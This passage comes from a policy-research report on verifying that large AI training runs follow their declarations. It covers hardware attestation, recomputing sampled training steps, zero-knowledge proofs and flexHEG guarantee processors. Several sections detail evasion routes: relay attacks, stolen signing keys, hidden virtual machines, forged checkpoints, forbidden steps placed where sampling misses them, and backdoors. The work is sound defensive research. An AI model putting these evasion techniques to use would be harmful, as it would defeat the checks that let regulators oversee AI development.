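It is less clear whether the previous generation of racks, Grace Blackwell NVL72, supports confidential computing. In a comparison of its host processors, Nvidia marks confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for its successor, Vera. But *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news article from Sina, reports that Nvidia extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell racks in October 2026. In the same announcement, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which a developer rents entire servers and manages all the software on them.

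Bare-metal deployment protects a developer's model from the company that owns the servers. An exempted run needs protection against the developer instead, because the verifier is checking the developer. The machines may still produce useful signed reports, but a verifier should not assume that a server is protected from its operator just because Nvidia calls it confidential.

In Nvidia's public descriptions, a single enclave extends no further than one rack. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, gave a talk on the company's "multi-node solution", which appears to mean joining the servers within a rack. They also listed problems that the industry still has to solve, including inconsistent implementations and the risk of relay and substitution attacks. In a relay attack, a machine that would fail the check passes the verifier's challenge to a clean machine and returns that machine's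 report. Because the report is genuine, the verifier will notice the attack only if it knows which devices belong together in which server.

For a run on several racks, a verifier could attest each rack separately and require the training program to encrypt all traffic between them, using keys created inside the enclaves. This is slow on older machines. As of August 2025, Nvidia's confidential modes were incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that lets a network card read and write an accelerator's memory directly. Without it, every exchange between servers has to go through the host's memory. Larch's declaration specifies H100s, so its 512 servers would be delayed this way at each of 300,000 training steps.

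On the newest hardware, Larch might not need a second rack. Nvidia rates one Rubin accelerator at 35 × 10^15 operations a second for training with four-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed, a rack of 72 would reach Larch's budget of 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP in about 46 days. This estimate is optimistic, because developers usually do parts of training with more precise numbers, which takes longer. But it suggests that one enclave could soon hold a whole run of this size. A developer with 100,000 accelerators would still need almost 1,400 racks to hold them.

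The protection slows computation only slightly, at least when a model is answering queries. In Nvidia's tests of a large Qwen model on B300 accelerators, confidential mode reduced output by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the workload. Training involves much more communication between accelerators, so the slowdown for a run like Larch could be different.

### Accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD

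Other companies' accelerators are less well documented. Jang writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that Google has mentioned TPU enclaves in the design of its private AI service. Both could be right if Google protects the TPUs in its own service but does not offer the feature to customers. A verifier would need reports it can check for itself, not just a description of the design.

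Amazon's Nitro Enclaves isolate programs on its cloud servers, but they do not cover the work of Trainium, its AI accelerator. Amazon does not appear to have published anything for Trainium that matches Nvidia's signed device reports. Nvidia's verification service accepts AMD's SEV-SNP as the host's half of a combined report, so an AMD processor can help to attest an Nvidia accelerator. This does not attest AMD's own accelerators, and there is little public evidence that they offer an equivalent to Nvidia's device reports.

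The leading developers use a mixture of chips. Jang points out that Anthropic trains and deploys models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, while OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD in October 2025. If a regulator accepted only accelerators that can produce a signed report, it would in effect require operators to use Nvidia for exempted runs. An operator with several kinds of chips could comply and then do its undeclared training on its non-Nvidia chips.

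### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that approved software was loaded, but that software can still do forbidden work, especially if it is a general-purpose program. PyTorch, a popular training framework, has the same hash whether a developer uses it to train a predictor or an agent, so a declaration that identified only the framework would allow almost any job. The hash therefore has to cover the particular training script and everything the script can call.

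Software can also change after the report. Someone who takes control of the kernel while the machine is running could alter the training program or replace a library it uses without changing the launch measurement. Designers of private AI services reduce this risk by leaving out everything the job does not need, such as remote login and tools for installing packages. A verifier could refuse to approve any system that includes them.

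Another problem is that a report describes only one virtual machine, and the hypervisor can start a second one on the same hardware. Neither has access to the other's activity. Gloria Z calls this "the gaping hole in this plan" and gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If the operator diverted 1 per cent of the capacity, the hidden work would reach 10^24 FLOP in roughly 100 days. The same proportion of Larch's cluster could perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP during the 35 declared days, twelve times the amount that the earlier example assumed would convert a predictor into an agent.

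One of Nvidia's standard configurations, used for its confidential containers, would help because it requires all the accelerators on a server to belong to a single confidential virtual machine, leaving none for a second. The verifier could insist on this configuration but would need evidence that the operator had kept to it, because the August 2025 software also allows several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own accelerator. The verifier also will not know to request a report from a server that the operator never registers.

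### Forged reports

In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves and defeat the attestation of Nvidia accelerators that relied on those enclaves.

Intel and AMD both responded that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their products' threat model, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Intel's advisory, *TEE.fail* (2025), kept the position the company had taken on earlier attacks. This position is reasonable if the main danger is a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator, because a cloud company can protect its buildings with cameras and locked cages. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect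 against.

For an exempted run, Schneier's view is the relevant one, even if the chipmakers' policy makes commercial sense, because that policy excludes the adversary the verifier is most worried about. That adversary is the operator, which owns the building, employs the guards, and may have had years alone with the machines.

An operator with a stolen key could sign any values it likes. The chipmaker can revoke the key's certificate, but only after somebody discovers the theft. The verifier would then also have to discard every earlier report signed with the key, perhaps including those for a run that finished months ago.

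The damage depends on which key the operator has. Each server has its own keys, so if the verifier checks for 512 different identities, the operator must steal keys from every server it wants to misreport. This gives some protection against an operator that secretly uses the whole cluster for another job, but less against one that tampers with the declared run. The servers combine their proposed changes to the model at each step, so one dishonest server could distort the result by sending a very large change, unless the program limits the size of these changes.

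The chipmaker's certifying key would be far more valuable. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify device keys can produce valid reports for chips they do not possess. A government that could compel or infiltrate a chipmaker might be able to do this for every cluster that uses the chipmaker's products.

Most of the remedies researchers have proposed would reduce how much the verifier has to trust one company or one key. A treaty could require signatures from several parties, so that an operator would need to compromise all of them. Chips could also use a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from tiny variations in its silicon, so the manufacturer would have no list of secret keys to lose or hand over. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their designs for security chips, which lets rival states inspect the logic, but those states could not easily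 confirm that a factory had built the published design. Gloria Z regards the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with enclaves.

Under other proposals, the verifier would look for contradictions in the reports, since some may be false. It could recompute samples of the run, or compare the reports with the data centre's power use and network traffic. It could also have an accelerator perform a quick calculation with the declared model's parameters. An accelerator holding a different model in its memory could not return the result in time. These tests are promising because an operator who forged a report would have to make all the other evidence match it. Tamper-evident enclosures and random inspections would make the keys harder to steal.

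*Technical Options* argues that such a system does not need to be perfect, as long as the drawbacks of cheating outweigh the benefits. That standard may be achievable for a company hoping to save a few months of development, but a state that expects a powerful agent to give it a decisive military advantage would accept much greater drawbacks.

### Software flaws and ageing signatures

Besides stealing a key through physical access, an attacker could defeat attestation by exploiting a flaw in software that the verifier has approved. The measurements would still match, because the flawed version is the one on the approved list. AI systems have become much better at finding such flaws. They have already found previously unknown ones in widely used software, and could find one in a kernel or an accelerator driver.

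The verifier can respond by approving as little software as possible and rejecting old versions as soon as the manufacturer fixes a flaw. For a five-week run like Larch, it should decide in advance what to do if someone discovers a serious flaw in the third week. Continuing would leave the remaining reports in doubt, while updating the software would change the declared hashes and require another round of attestation. The verifier's own computers need protection too, since an intruder who altered the list of reference values could make a forbidden program look approved.

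A weakness in the signature algorithm itself would be harder to repair. Signatures usually cover a hash of the message, and some hash functions that engineers once relied on have failed. Researchers produced two different messages with the same MD5 hash in 2004 and two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. These failures don't mean that attestation signatures are unsafe today, but if researchers broke one of the algorithms involved, an operator could forge reports without opening a server, and the same method would work on every chip that used the algorithm.

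Manufacturers can replace most software with an update, but they build the device key and the first signature check into the silicon, and chips stay in use for years. In Intel's sample result, the certificate for the reference values of Nvidia's driver expires in December 2027, while the certificate chain for the accelerator's own report expires on 31 December 9999. A regulator could require a second signature from a separate, replaceable module that uses a newer algorithm. The verifier should also store and date each report as soon as it arrives. If someone breaks the algorithm in 2030, the operator could forge new reports about Larch, but it could not change the ones the verifier received in January 2027.

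## Logging the run and recomputing samples of it

The signed reports from Larch's 512 servers show which program each server loaded, but not what the program then did. The verifier can check this by requiring the operator to keep a record of the run and then repeating parts of the calculation. Suppose the record contains the model's state before and after step 90,000. If the verifier runs the declared program from the first state on the declared batch of data and doesn't get the second state, either the record is false or a machine made an error.

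*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned this idea into a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model. Much of the later work fills a gap in the scheme or tries to reduce its overhead.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

Shavit's scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, firmware on an accelerator pauses the job and copies the part of the model in that chip's memory to storage that the operator controls.
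2. The firmware hashes the copy. It either keeps the hash in memory that only firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The operator keeps a training transcript, which consists of the code and settings, the data in the order the program used it, and a series of checkpoints.
4. The verifier later reads the hashes from a selection of chips and asks the operator for the matching copies.
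5. The verifier recomputes stretches of training between checkpoints to test whether the transcript really leads to the snapshots.

The snapshots have to come at unpredictable moments, because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless parameters before each one. They can be rare, though. Shavit's calculations assume that each chip takes one every ten days on average, which comes to about 410 a day for Larch's 4,096 chips. If the operator spent an hour training an unrelated agent on the whole cluster, about 17 snapshots would contain parameters that fit nowhere in the transcript.

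Shavit also proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering and read the chips' logs directly. If an owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 of them a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP. A run four times as large occupies more chips, so examining about 770 a year would give the same chance of catching it. Shavit estimates that policing runs of that larger size worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

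The firmware also has to find the parameters, which different programs store in different regions of memory. Shavit suggests saving a copy of the compiled code with each snapshot so inspectors can later work out where the parameters were.

### Forged transcripts

A snapshot is of little use if the operator can invent a training history that leads to it. In the crudest forgery Shavit considers, the operator claims that the snapshot shows the random starting parameters and that no training has taken place. An operator could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Larch prevents both by requiring every run to start from a short declared seed.

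Research on model theft has produced subtler forgeries. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced recomputation as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model rather than stolen it. A thief has the finished model but not the checkpoints that led to it, so the method is secure only if inventing plausible checkpoints takes more compute than training.

Forging a training log often takes less computation than doing the training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to two choices that verifiers had made. The first was to accept small differences between the recorded and recomputed parameters. This lets a forger place fake checkpoints along a straight line from some starting point to the stolen model, each within the permitted distance of the next. The second was to save work by rechecking only the largest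 updates, because verifiers expected forgeries to contain suspicious jumps. A forger who knows this rule can control which updates the verifier checks. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how deep learning behaves.

An operator with an exempted run is in a stronger position than a thief because it knows the true history of its model and may be willing to pay for a second full run to conceal the first. It could train an honest predictor to show the verifier and an agent for its own use. The predictor's transcript would pass every test, and only the snapshots, which come from the chips that did the work, would contain evidence of the agent.

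*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defences. One is to calculate the random seed from the training data's hashes and a short number that the operator chooses. The seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single record changes both completely, so the operator cannot design records that steer the model from convenient starting parameters to a result the operator already has. Larch's declaration would be stronger if its seed were calculated this way instead of being an arbitrary 48151.

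The other defence relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. The verifier can test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data that the operator says came just before it. An invented checkpoint will not show the expected improvement. Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and on published models with up to a billion parameters. Checking 1 per cent of the data took about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training.

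The memorization test cannot find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to try. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added GitHub code equal to 5 per cent of one segment's data, and the test did not detect it. But the parameters had changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and retraining it exposed the addition. They concede that a modest addition in a few segments would go undetected.

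Their protocol also excludes reinforcement learning and models that train together, since some of the data does not exist until the run produces it. This is a serious problem for Larch, because a third of its Predictor's training text consists of explanations that the Explainer writes during the run. No seed or hash can commit the operator to those explanations beforehand. The verifier could regenerate each one from the recorded model and random numbers, but only if repeating the calculation gives exactly the same result.

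### Why two honest calculations disagree

Recomputing part of a training run normally does not reproduce the logged result exactly. Accelerators do most training in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the order in which numbers are added affects the answer. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

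An accelerator splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different chips divide the work differently, and that delays in reading memory can also change the order of the additions. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other reasons that results differ between chips. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same random seed can also produce different numbers on different chips.

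These differences begin in the last digits, but every training step builds on the one before, so two honest runs drift apart. Generated text can diverge suddenly, because when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

One response is to set a tolerance. Let θ₀ be the recorded parameters at the start of a segment, θ₁ the recorded parameters at the end, and θ₁′ the verifier's own result. Choi and colleagues compare the gap between the two results with the average distance the parameters moved:

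error = ‖θ₁′ − θ₁‖ / ½(‖θ₁′ − θ₀‖ + ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖)

The double bars stand for distance. If both results lie 10 units from the start and 0.2 units from each other, the error is 2 per cent. The verifier can repeat some honest segments to see how large the error normally gets, and set the limit a little higher. The verifier will accept forgeries if the limit is too loose and reject honest work if it is too tight. Fang and colleagues argue that nobody yet understands the noise well enough to choose the best value. Whatever the limit, an operator can make any change that keeps the error within it.

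Srivastava and colleagues instead remove the disagreement between chips. Their method does each calculation with extra digits, then rounds the result to the precision the model needs. Two chips will usually round to the same number, but they can differ when the result lies close to the midpoint between two possible values. In those cases the operator records whether it rounded up or down, and the verifier copies the decision. In their tests, the method gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU, but only with small models, the largest being a 117-million-parameter GPT-2.

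Because a correct recomputation matches the original exactly, the two sides can compare hashes instead of whole models. If an auditor has repeated an entire run and reached a different result, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the two runs differ. The two sides compare the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For Larch's 200 checkpoints this takes at most eight comparisons, and a judge then has to recompute only the segment leading up to that checkpoint. This is a good way to settle a dispute, but it requires a full second run.

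The third option is to fix the order of operations from the start. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism (getting the same answer every time on the same machine) from reproducibility (getting it on different hardware too). The overhead depends heavily on which one the verifier needs.

Determinism slows training fairly little. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports a measured slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent when training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Most of the slowdown came from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic attention can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 per cent, and offers a schedule that makes the slowest part up to 1.28 times faster. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard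 in industry. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) cites an October 2026 Nvidia post on scaling up deterministic pretraining with Nvidia's own software.

Reproducibility across different hardware slows training much more. Donaghy and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 H100s for about four weeks, using a system that lets anyone repeat any step on an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get the same result to the last bit. It processed 217,000 tokens a second, compared with 1.14 million for standard software on the same machines. Hashing the model's state at every step reduced the system's speed to 169,000 tokens a second. Even without hashing, Larch's 29 days of computation would take almost five months at a fifth of normal speed.

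A regulator should therefore own some of the same chips as the operators it licenses. If it has H100s, it can check Larch exactly, with no overhead beyond that of making the run deterministic, and it can also regenerate the Explainer's text. A rival state that cannot buy those chips would have to accept either results that match only within a tolerance or a much slower run.

Exact checking can also wrongly flag an honest operator, because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Larch would take about 2.9 million GPU-hours, so it might contain 29 to 290 bad steps. The verifier therefore has to allow for isolated failures, and a dishonest operator could try to pass off tampering as a chip error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing tampering from chip errors as an open problem.

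### How many steps to check

A verifier cannot afford to repeat every run in full. Suppose that a fraction f of the steps in a record are false. A step chosen at random is genuine with probability 1 − f. If the verifier chooses s steps independently, the probability that all of them are genuine is (1 − f)^s, so the chance of catching at least one false step is:

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1 per cent of the steps are false, 300 samples give a 95 per cent chance of catching the operator, and 459 give 99 per cent. These sample sizes don't depend on the length of the run, which makes sampling attractive for large runs. For Larch, recomputing 459 of the 300,000 steps would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about three days on 64 H100s.

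The difficulty is that 1 per cent of a large run is a lot of computation:

| False steps in Larch | Computation in those steps (FLOP) | Chance of detection with 300 samples | Chance of detection with 459 samples | Samples needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4 × 10^22 | 95% | 99% | 459 |
| 750 | 1 × 10^22 | 53% | 68% | 1,840 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 10% | 14% | 13,800 |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 0.1% | 0.15% | Nearly every step |

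If an operator hid forbidden training in Larch using 10^22 FLOP, the amount assumed earlier for turning a predictor into an agent, they would have almost a one-in-three chance of passing 459 checks. Planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, might take far less. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few data points can be enough, and they propose having many volunteers check different steps until they have covered the whole run. This suits a public model, but the total work is at least as much as training it again.

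The verifier is more likely to catch forbidden training if it checks some steps more heavily than others. Later training may partly undo the effects of early forbidden steps, so an operator would probably prefer to put them near the end. Recomputing all of the last 1,500 steps before the released checkpoint would use only 0.5 per cent of Larch's budget. The verifier could also recheck any segment in which the parameters moved unusually far, as Choi and colleagues suggest, and spread random samples over the rest. The random samples are essential because the operator could otherwise put the forbidden steps in segments the fixed rules do not cover.

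The operator must also commit to its record before it learns which steps the verifier will check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the operator hashes its checkpoints into a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one and lets the operator prove later that a particular item was included, and then publishes the final hash. The verifier then chooses segments using a random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. *OVIG* (2026) adds that the sequence must begin at the declared starting model and end at the one the operator delivers, with each segment starting where the previous one ended. The operator therefore cannot simply omit a false stretch from the record, because at least one segment would have to bridge the gap.

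Storage is another constraint, because the verifier needs the model's full state at the start of any step it repeats. Larch saves a checkpoint only every 1,500 steps, so reaching 459 random steps from those checkpoints would mean replaying more than half of the run. Saving the state at every step would avoid this, but each copy would take about 1.4 terabytes (assuming 12 bytes per parameter), and the full set would take more than 400 petabytes. *SciCheck* solves this by drawing the samples during the run. The operator keeps the segments the verifier has chosen and deletes the others, so at any time it only has to store the samples and a limited stretch of the run. For Larch, a stretch of 100 steps would take about 144 terabytes.

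### Who is allowed to recompute

Recomputing even one step requires all the model's parameters, so a single sample would give the verifier the entire model. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier who can see the data and parameters and will keep them secret. A company might trust its own national regulator with that access, but a state would be very unlikely to give its best model to a rival.

Shavit's alternative is a data centre that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. At first, the operator gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. For the audit, the operator brings the real files into the building. Machines there check that the files match the hashes and repeat the chosen segments, and only the verdict leaves the building. The verifier can also run its own programs there to examine the data or test the finished model.

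Both sides would have to trust the chips in this building, and the building would need equipment that can run the newest models. Shavit admits that maintaining such clusters could be quite difficult. For the exemption, auditors would still have to read the training program. They could read it inside the building, but they would remember it after they left.

An enclave could do the same job without a shared building. Both sides would approve a checking program, and the enclave would run it and sign a report containing only the result. But whoever hosts the machine might break its security. An operator could then forge a pass with stolen keys, or a verifier could copy the model, so it would still be safer to keep the machine on neutral ground.

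Enclaves can also produce evidence during training, so that nobody has to repeat the training to check it. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes two such systems. The first, Laminator, runs the training program inside an Intel SGX enclave. Software in the enclave hashes the training data, the settings, the model's architecture and the finished model, and the processor signs all four hashes together. The signed statement means that this data and these settings produced this model. Similar statements can cover the make-up of a dataset or a model's test score, so a regulator can check a claimed property without seeing the data behind it.

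In tests on small classifiers, such as networks that sort face images or film reviews, Laminator added at most 0.32 per cent to training time. But Laminator relies on SGX, which runs on ordinary processors, and these are far too slow for large language models. Its successor, PAL*M, combines Intel's newer enclaves with an H100 GPU, and its developers tested it on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It added 0.01 per cent to training time when the whole dataset fitted in protected memory and 5.66 per cent when the data stayed on an ordinary disk.

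Larch's dataset would certainly have to stay on disk, where the operator could swap records after the enclave had checked them. PAL*M guards against this with a hash that it updates as each record arrives. The final hash is the same whatever order the records arrive in, which suits random sampling. But an exempted run would need a separate record of the order, because Choi and colleagues rely on a fixed order to stop forgeries.

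### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In principle this would solve the confidentiality problem, since the operator could prove it had followed the declaration without showing anyone the model. The verifier also wouldn't have to trust an enclave to report the result correctly.

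The obstacle has been computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a small image classifier. Its own system avoids this problem by proving a finished model's performance instead of its training. The operator commits to the model, the auditor chooses some text, and the operator proves how well the model predicts it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Larch's operator could use such a proof to show that the released checkpoint had the claimed test score, but not how the model had acquired its abilities.

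In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a proposal to verify the training itself. They think a working version for the largest models is about 36 months away, which would be mid-2029. They expect specially designed verification chips to take six to ten years.

In this design, the operator first publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting parameters and a description of the training step. During the run, the operator's accelerators hash several intermediate results in every layer at every step. A device on the network cables separately hashes the traffic between servers, so the operator cannot make up a consistent record of a run that never happened. When the auditor picks a step, the operator repeats it on its own machines and produces a proof that randomly chosen numbers in the calculation are correct and match the published hashes.

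The same sampling formula applies within each step. If 1 per cent of the numbers in a table of results are wrong, checking a random sample of 4,605 would miss all the errors with a probability of about 10^-20. The operator could also commit in advance to limits on the whole run, such as a maximum number of FLOP or a ban on reinforcement learning, and prove at each step that it had kept to them.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run, mostly because of deterministic training. They cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge methods would cost roughly 500,000 times as much as the training itself. Their method is cheaper mainly because it checks samples of the arithmetic instead of all of it. A complete proof of one step of a 405-billion-parameter model would still occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours, so the auditor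 would request only a few of these, along with thousands of smaller proofs.

Little of this exists yet. The team has measured the cost of determinism and of a preliminary version of the hashing, but it has only assumed a speed for the proof software, and says the assumption may be optimistic. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the step that calculates the parameter changes, for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. The target for a first demonstration is a model with a million parameters, and Larch's Predictor has 100,000 times as many. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and accept that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the mechanisms that treaties most need.

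The 36-month estimate also applies only to the simplest kind of run. The basic design assumes one data centre and a model that uses all its parameters for every token. It cannot monitor traffic between accelerators inside the same server, and it excludes reinforcement learning because the model generates some of its own training data. Larch's Explainer also generates some of its own training data, so a Scientist AI run would need at least part of the planned extension for reinforcement learning.

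The design keeps the description of the training step private and shows the auditor only its hash. That is acceptable for a rule that limits total computation, but the exemption requires checking that the training signal depends only on the fixed dataset. To check this, the verifier would have to either read the description or turn "this run trains only a predictor" into a statement precise enough for the operator to prove.

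## Adding a separate processor that watches the accelerator

Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs rely on records produced by the operator's own machines. Another approach is to put a second, much smaller processor beside each accelerator and give it rules the operator cannot change. This processor would check the work during the run and send the verifier only a signed result, so nobody outside would need a copy of the model.

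The most detailed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It combines the guarantee processor with a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering.

### From a memo to a design

The original concept came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, appeared in August 2024 on the website of Yoshua Bengio, the lead author of the Scientist AI proposal. It rated the necessary components at 2 to 6 on a scale of technological readiness, below its target of at least 7, and predicted that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

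In an interim report published the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described a first architecture and a proof of concept, which was then being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend the proof of concept to meet all their security requirements.

ARIA then commissioned three longer reports, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, *Technical Options* covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses treaties.

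The 2025 reports are less ambitious than Dalrymple's original idea, in which the device would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself and never have to report to anyone. Petrie and colleagues judged this infeasible for early versions, because nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check, or justifiably trust an untested device to be flawless. They therefore widened the definition to include devices that only verify, and accepted that owners would have to share some information and admit inspectors. This change suits an exempted run because the verifier needs evidence more than control.

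Most of the system exists only as a design. *Technical Options* mentions a prototype that measures power use at high resolution but reports no results from it. Measuring power is also only a small part of the full design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules". In April 2026, Ansari placed on-chip metering, including flexHEG, at the second-lowest of four feasibility levels, which is for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

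Some of the components are already on sale, such as network cards that encrypt traffic at full speed. *Technical Options* estimates that designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years and that developing a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million. Commercial demand might help fund this work. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, for example, suggests that data centres could use such technology to prove that nobody had altered their customers' workloads.

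### What the guarantee processor can read

The guarantee processor would be a general-purpose chip with its own clock, random number generator and signing key. *Technical Options* proposes that it ideally have 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, enough to repeat the work of one of that chip's 192 main computing units. It could then recompute about 0.5 per cent of the accelerator's work. By comparison, rechecking 459 of Larch's 300,000 steps covers 0.15 per cent of the run.

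The guarantee processor and the accelerator would be different kinds of chip, so the rounding problem would arise again. Designers would have to choose between slower, reproducible arithmetic and a tolerance for small differences in the results.

Recomputation also requires accurate information about what the accelerator did. There are five possible sources:

| Source | What it could show | Main weakness |
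|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model's parameters and the results of each operation | Other components relay the data and could return false values |
| Instructions | Which operations the program requested | The accelerator might not carry them out as written |
| Network traffic | Which accelerators exchanged data, and what they sent | Covers only the traffic that passes the measuring point |
| Performance counters | How many operations the chip performed and how much data it moved | Engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can reach them |
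| Power use | The rough type and intensity of the work | Too coarse to identify a particular calculation |

The accelerator's memory is the most informative source, but Nvidia's confidential modes blocked direct access to it in 2025. An operator would have had to choose between running the accelerator in an enclave and letting an outside guarantee processor read its memory. Power use is much less informative, but it is hard to fake without altering the hardware.

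Using several sources together makes deception harder. Suppose a Larch server gives the guarantee processor a recording of honest memory contents while the accelerators train something else. The server's power use and its traffic with the other 511 servers would also have to match the recording, second by second. An operator could try to fake those readings too, unless the sensors were inside the secure enclosure.

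The record would be fairly small. *Technical Options* estimates that describing an accelerator's operations takes about 10 kilobytes a second. Over Larch's 35 days, this comes to about 30 gigabytes per accelerator and 124 terabytes for the cluster. With a million accelerators, the combined log would grow by 10 gigabytes a second, too fast to copy to every device. The guarantee processors would therefore have to analyse it in pieces and exchange signed summaries, which they could combine into a single statement, for example that the run stayed within its FLOP budget.

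### Where to put it

A guarantee processor would have the best access to the accelerator if it were on the same chip. Nvidia reportedly builds 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores into each GPU, and some of them run a system processor that can reach everything on the chip. New firmware might turn these cores into a guarantee processor, whose signals would be hard to tamper with because they would never leave the chip. But only Nvidia can sign that firmware, and outsiders would struggle to audit a proprietary chip. For future accelerators, Dalrymple (2025) proposed a separate, isolated processor on the same piece of silicon in the talk *flexHEG*.

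The second option is to put the processor in the high-bandwidth memory beside the accelerator, which holds the parameters and intermediate results. A processor there could take snapshots and check calculations without relying on other components to relay the data. The same design could work with several companies' accelerators. Memory makers are trying to add computing ability to these chips, but the versions on sale in 2025 had little or none that was reprogrammable.

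*Technical Options* recommends the network card for developers who do not make accelerators. Modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and they can read accelerator memory. Operators can also replace them with cards from another manufacturer, as Amazon does in its Nvidia racks. However, a network card handles only traffic that leaves the server. The eight H100s in a Larch server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between accelerators, so the card would miss that traffic.

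The easiest part to replace is the server management module, a plug-in board that controls the server and already receives power readings. It might also be able to read accelerator memory. But the data used in training does not pass through it, so the module is easier to deceive.

A domestic regulator might accept new firmware from Nvidia because it has legal power over the company or its customers. A rival state would probably prefer a network card, which it could inspect or help build.

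### The interlock

An attacker can fool a device that only takes measurements from the side by sending it false data while the accelerator receives the real data. An interlock avoids this by sitting on the data path. In the full design, all instructions and data entering or leaving the enclosure must pass through the interlock, so the guarantee processor can read everything the accelerator receives and block what the rules forbid.

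The interlock also shows how accelerators work together. Each one on its own appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications, and only the data they exchange can show whether 4,096 of them are training one model or 40. Because the guarantee processor checks what goes in and out, its designers need to know less about the accelerator's internal workings, which makes the processor easier to adapt to new chips.

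The disadvantage is that the interlock must keep up with the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, another 900 over NVLink, and another 128 over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the server. An interlock that carried this traffic might need an upgrade whenever accelerators became faster. *Technical Options* therefore favors letting existing hardware move the data. The guarantee processor would only read from a buffer on the path and control the encryption.

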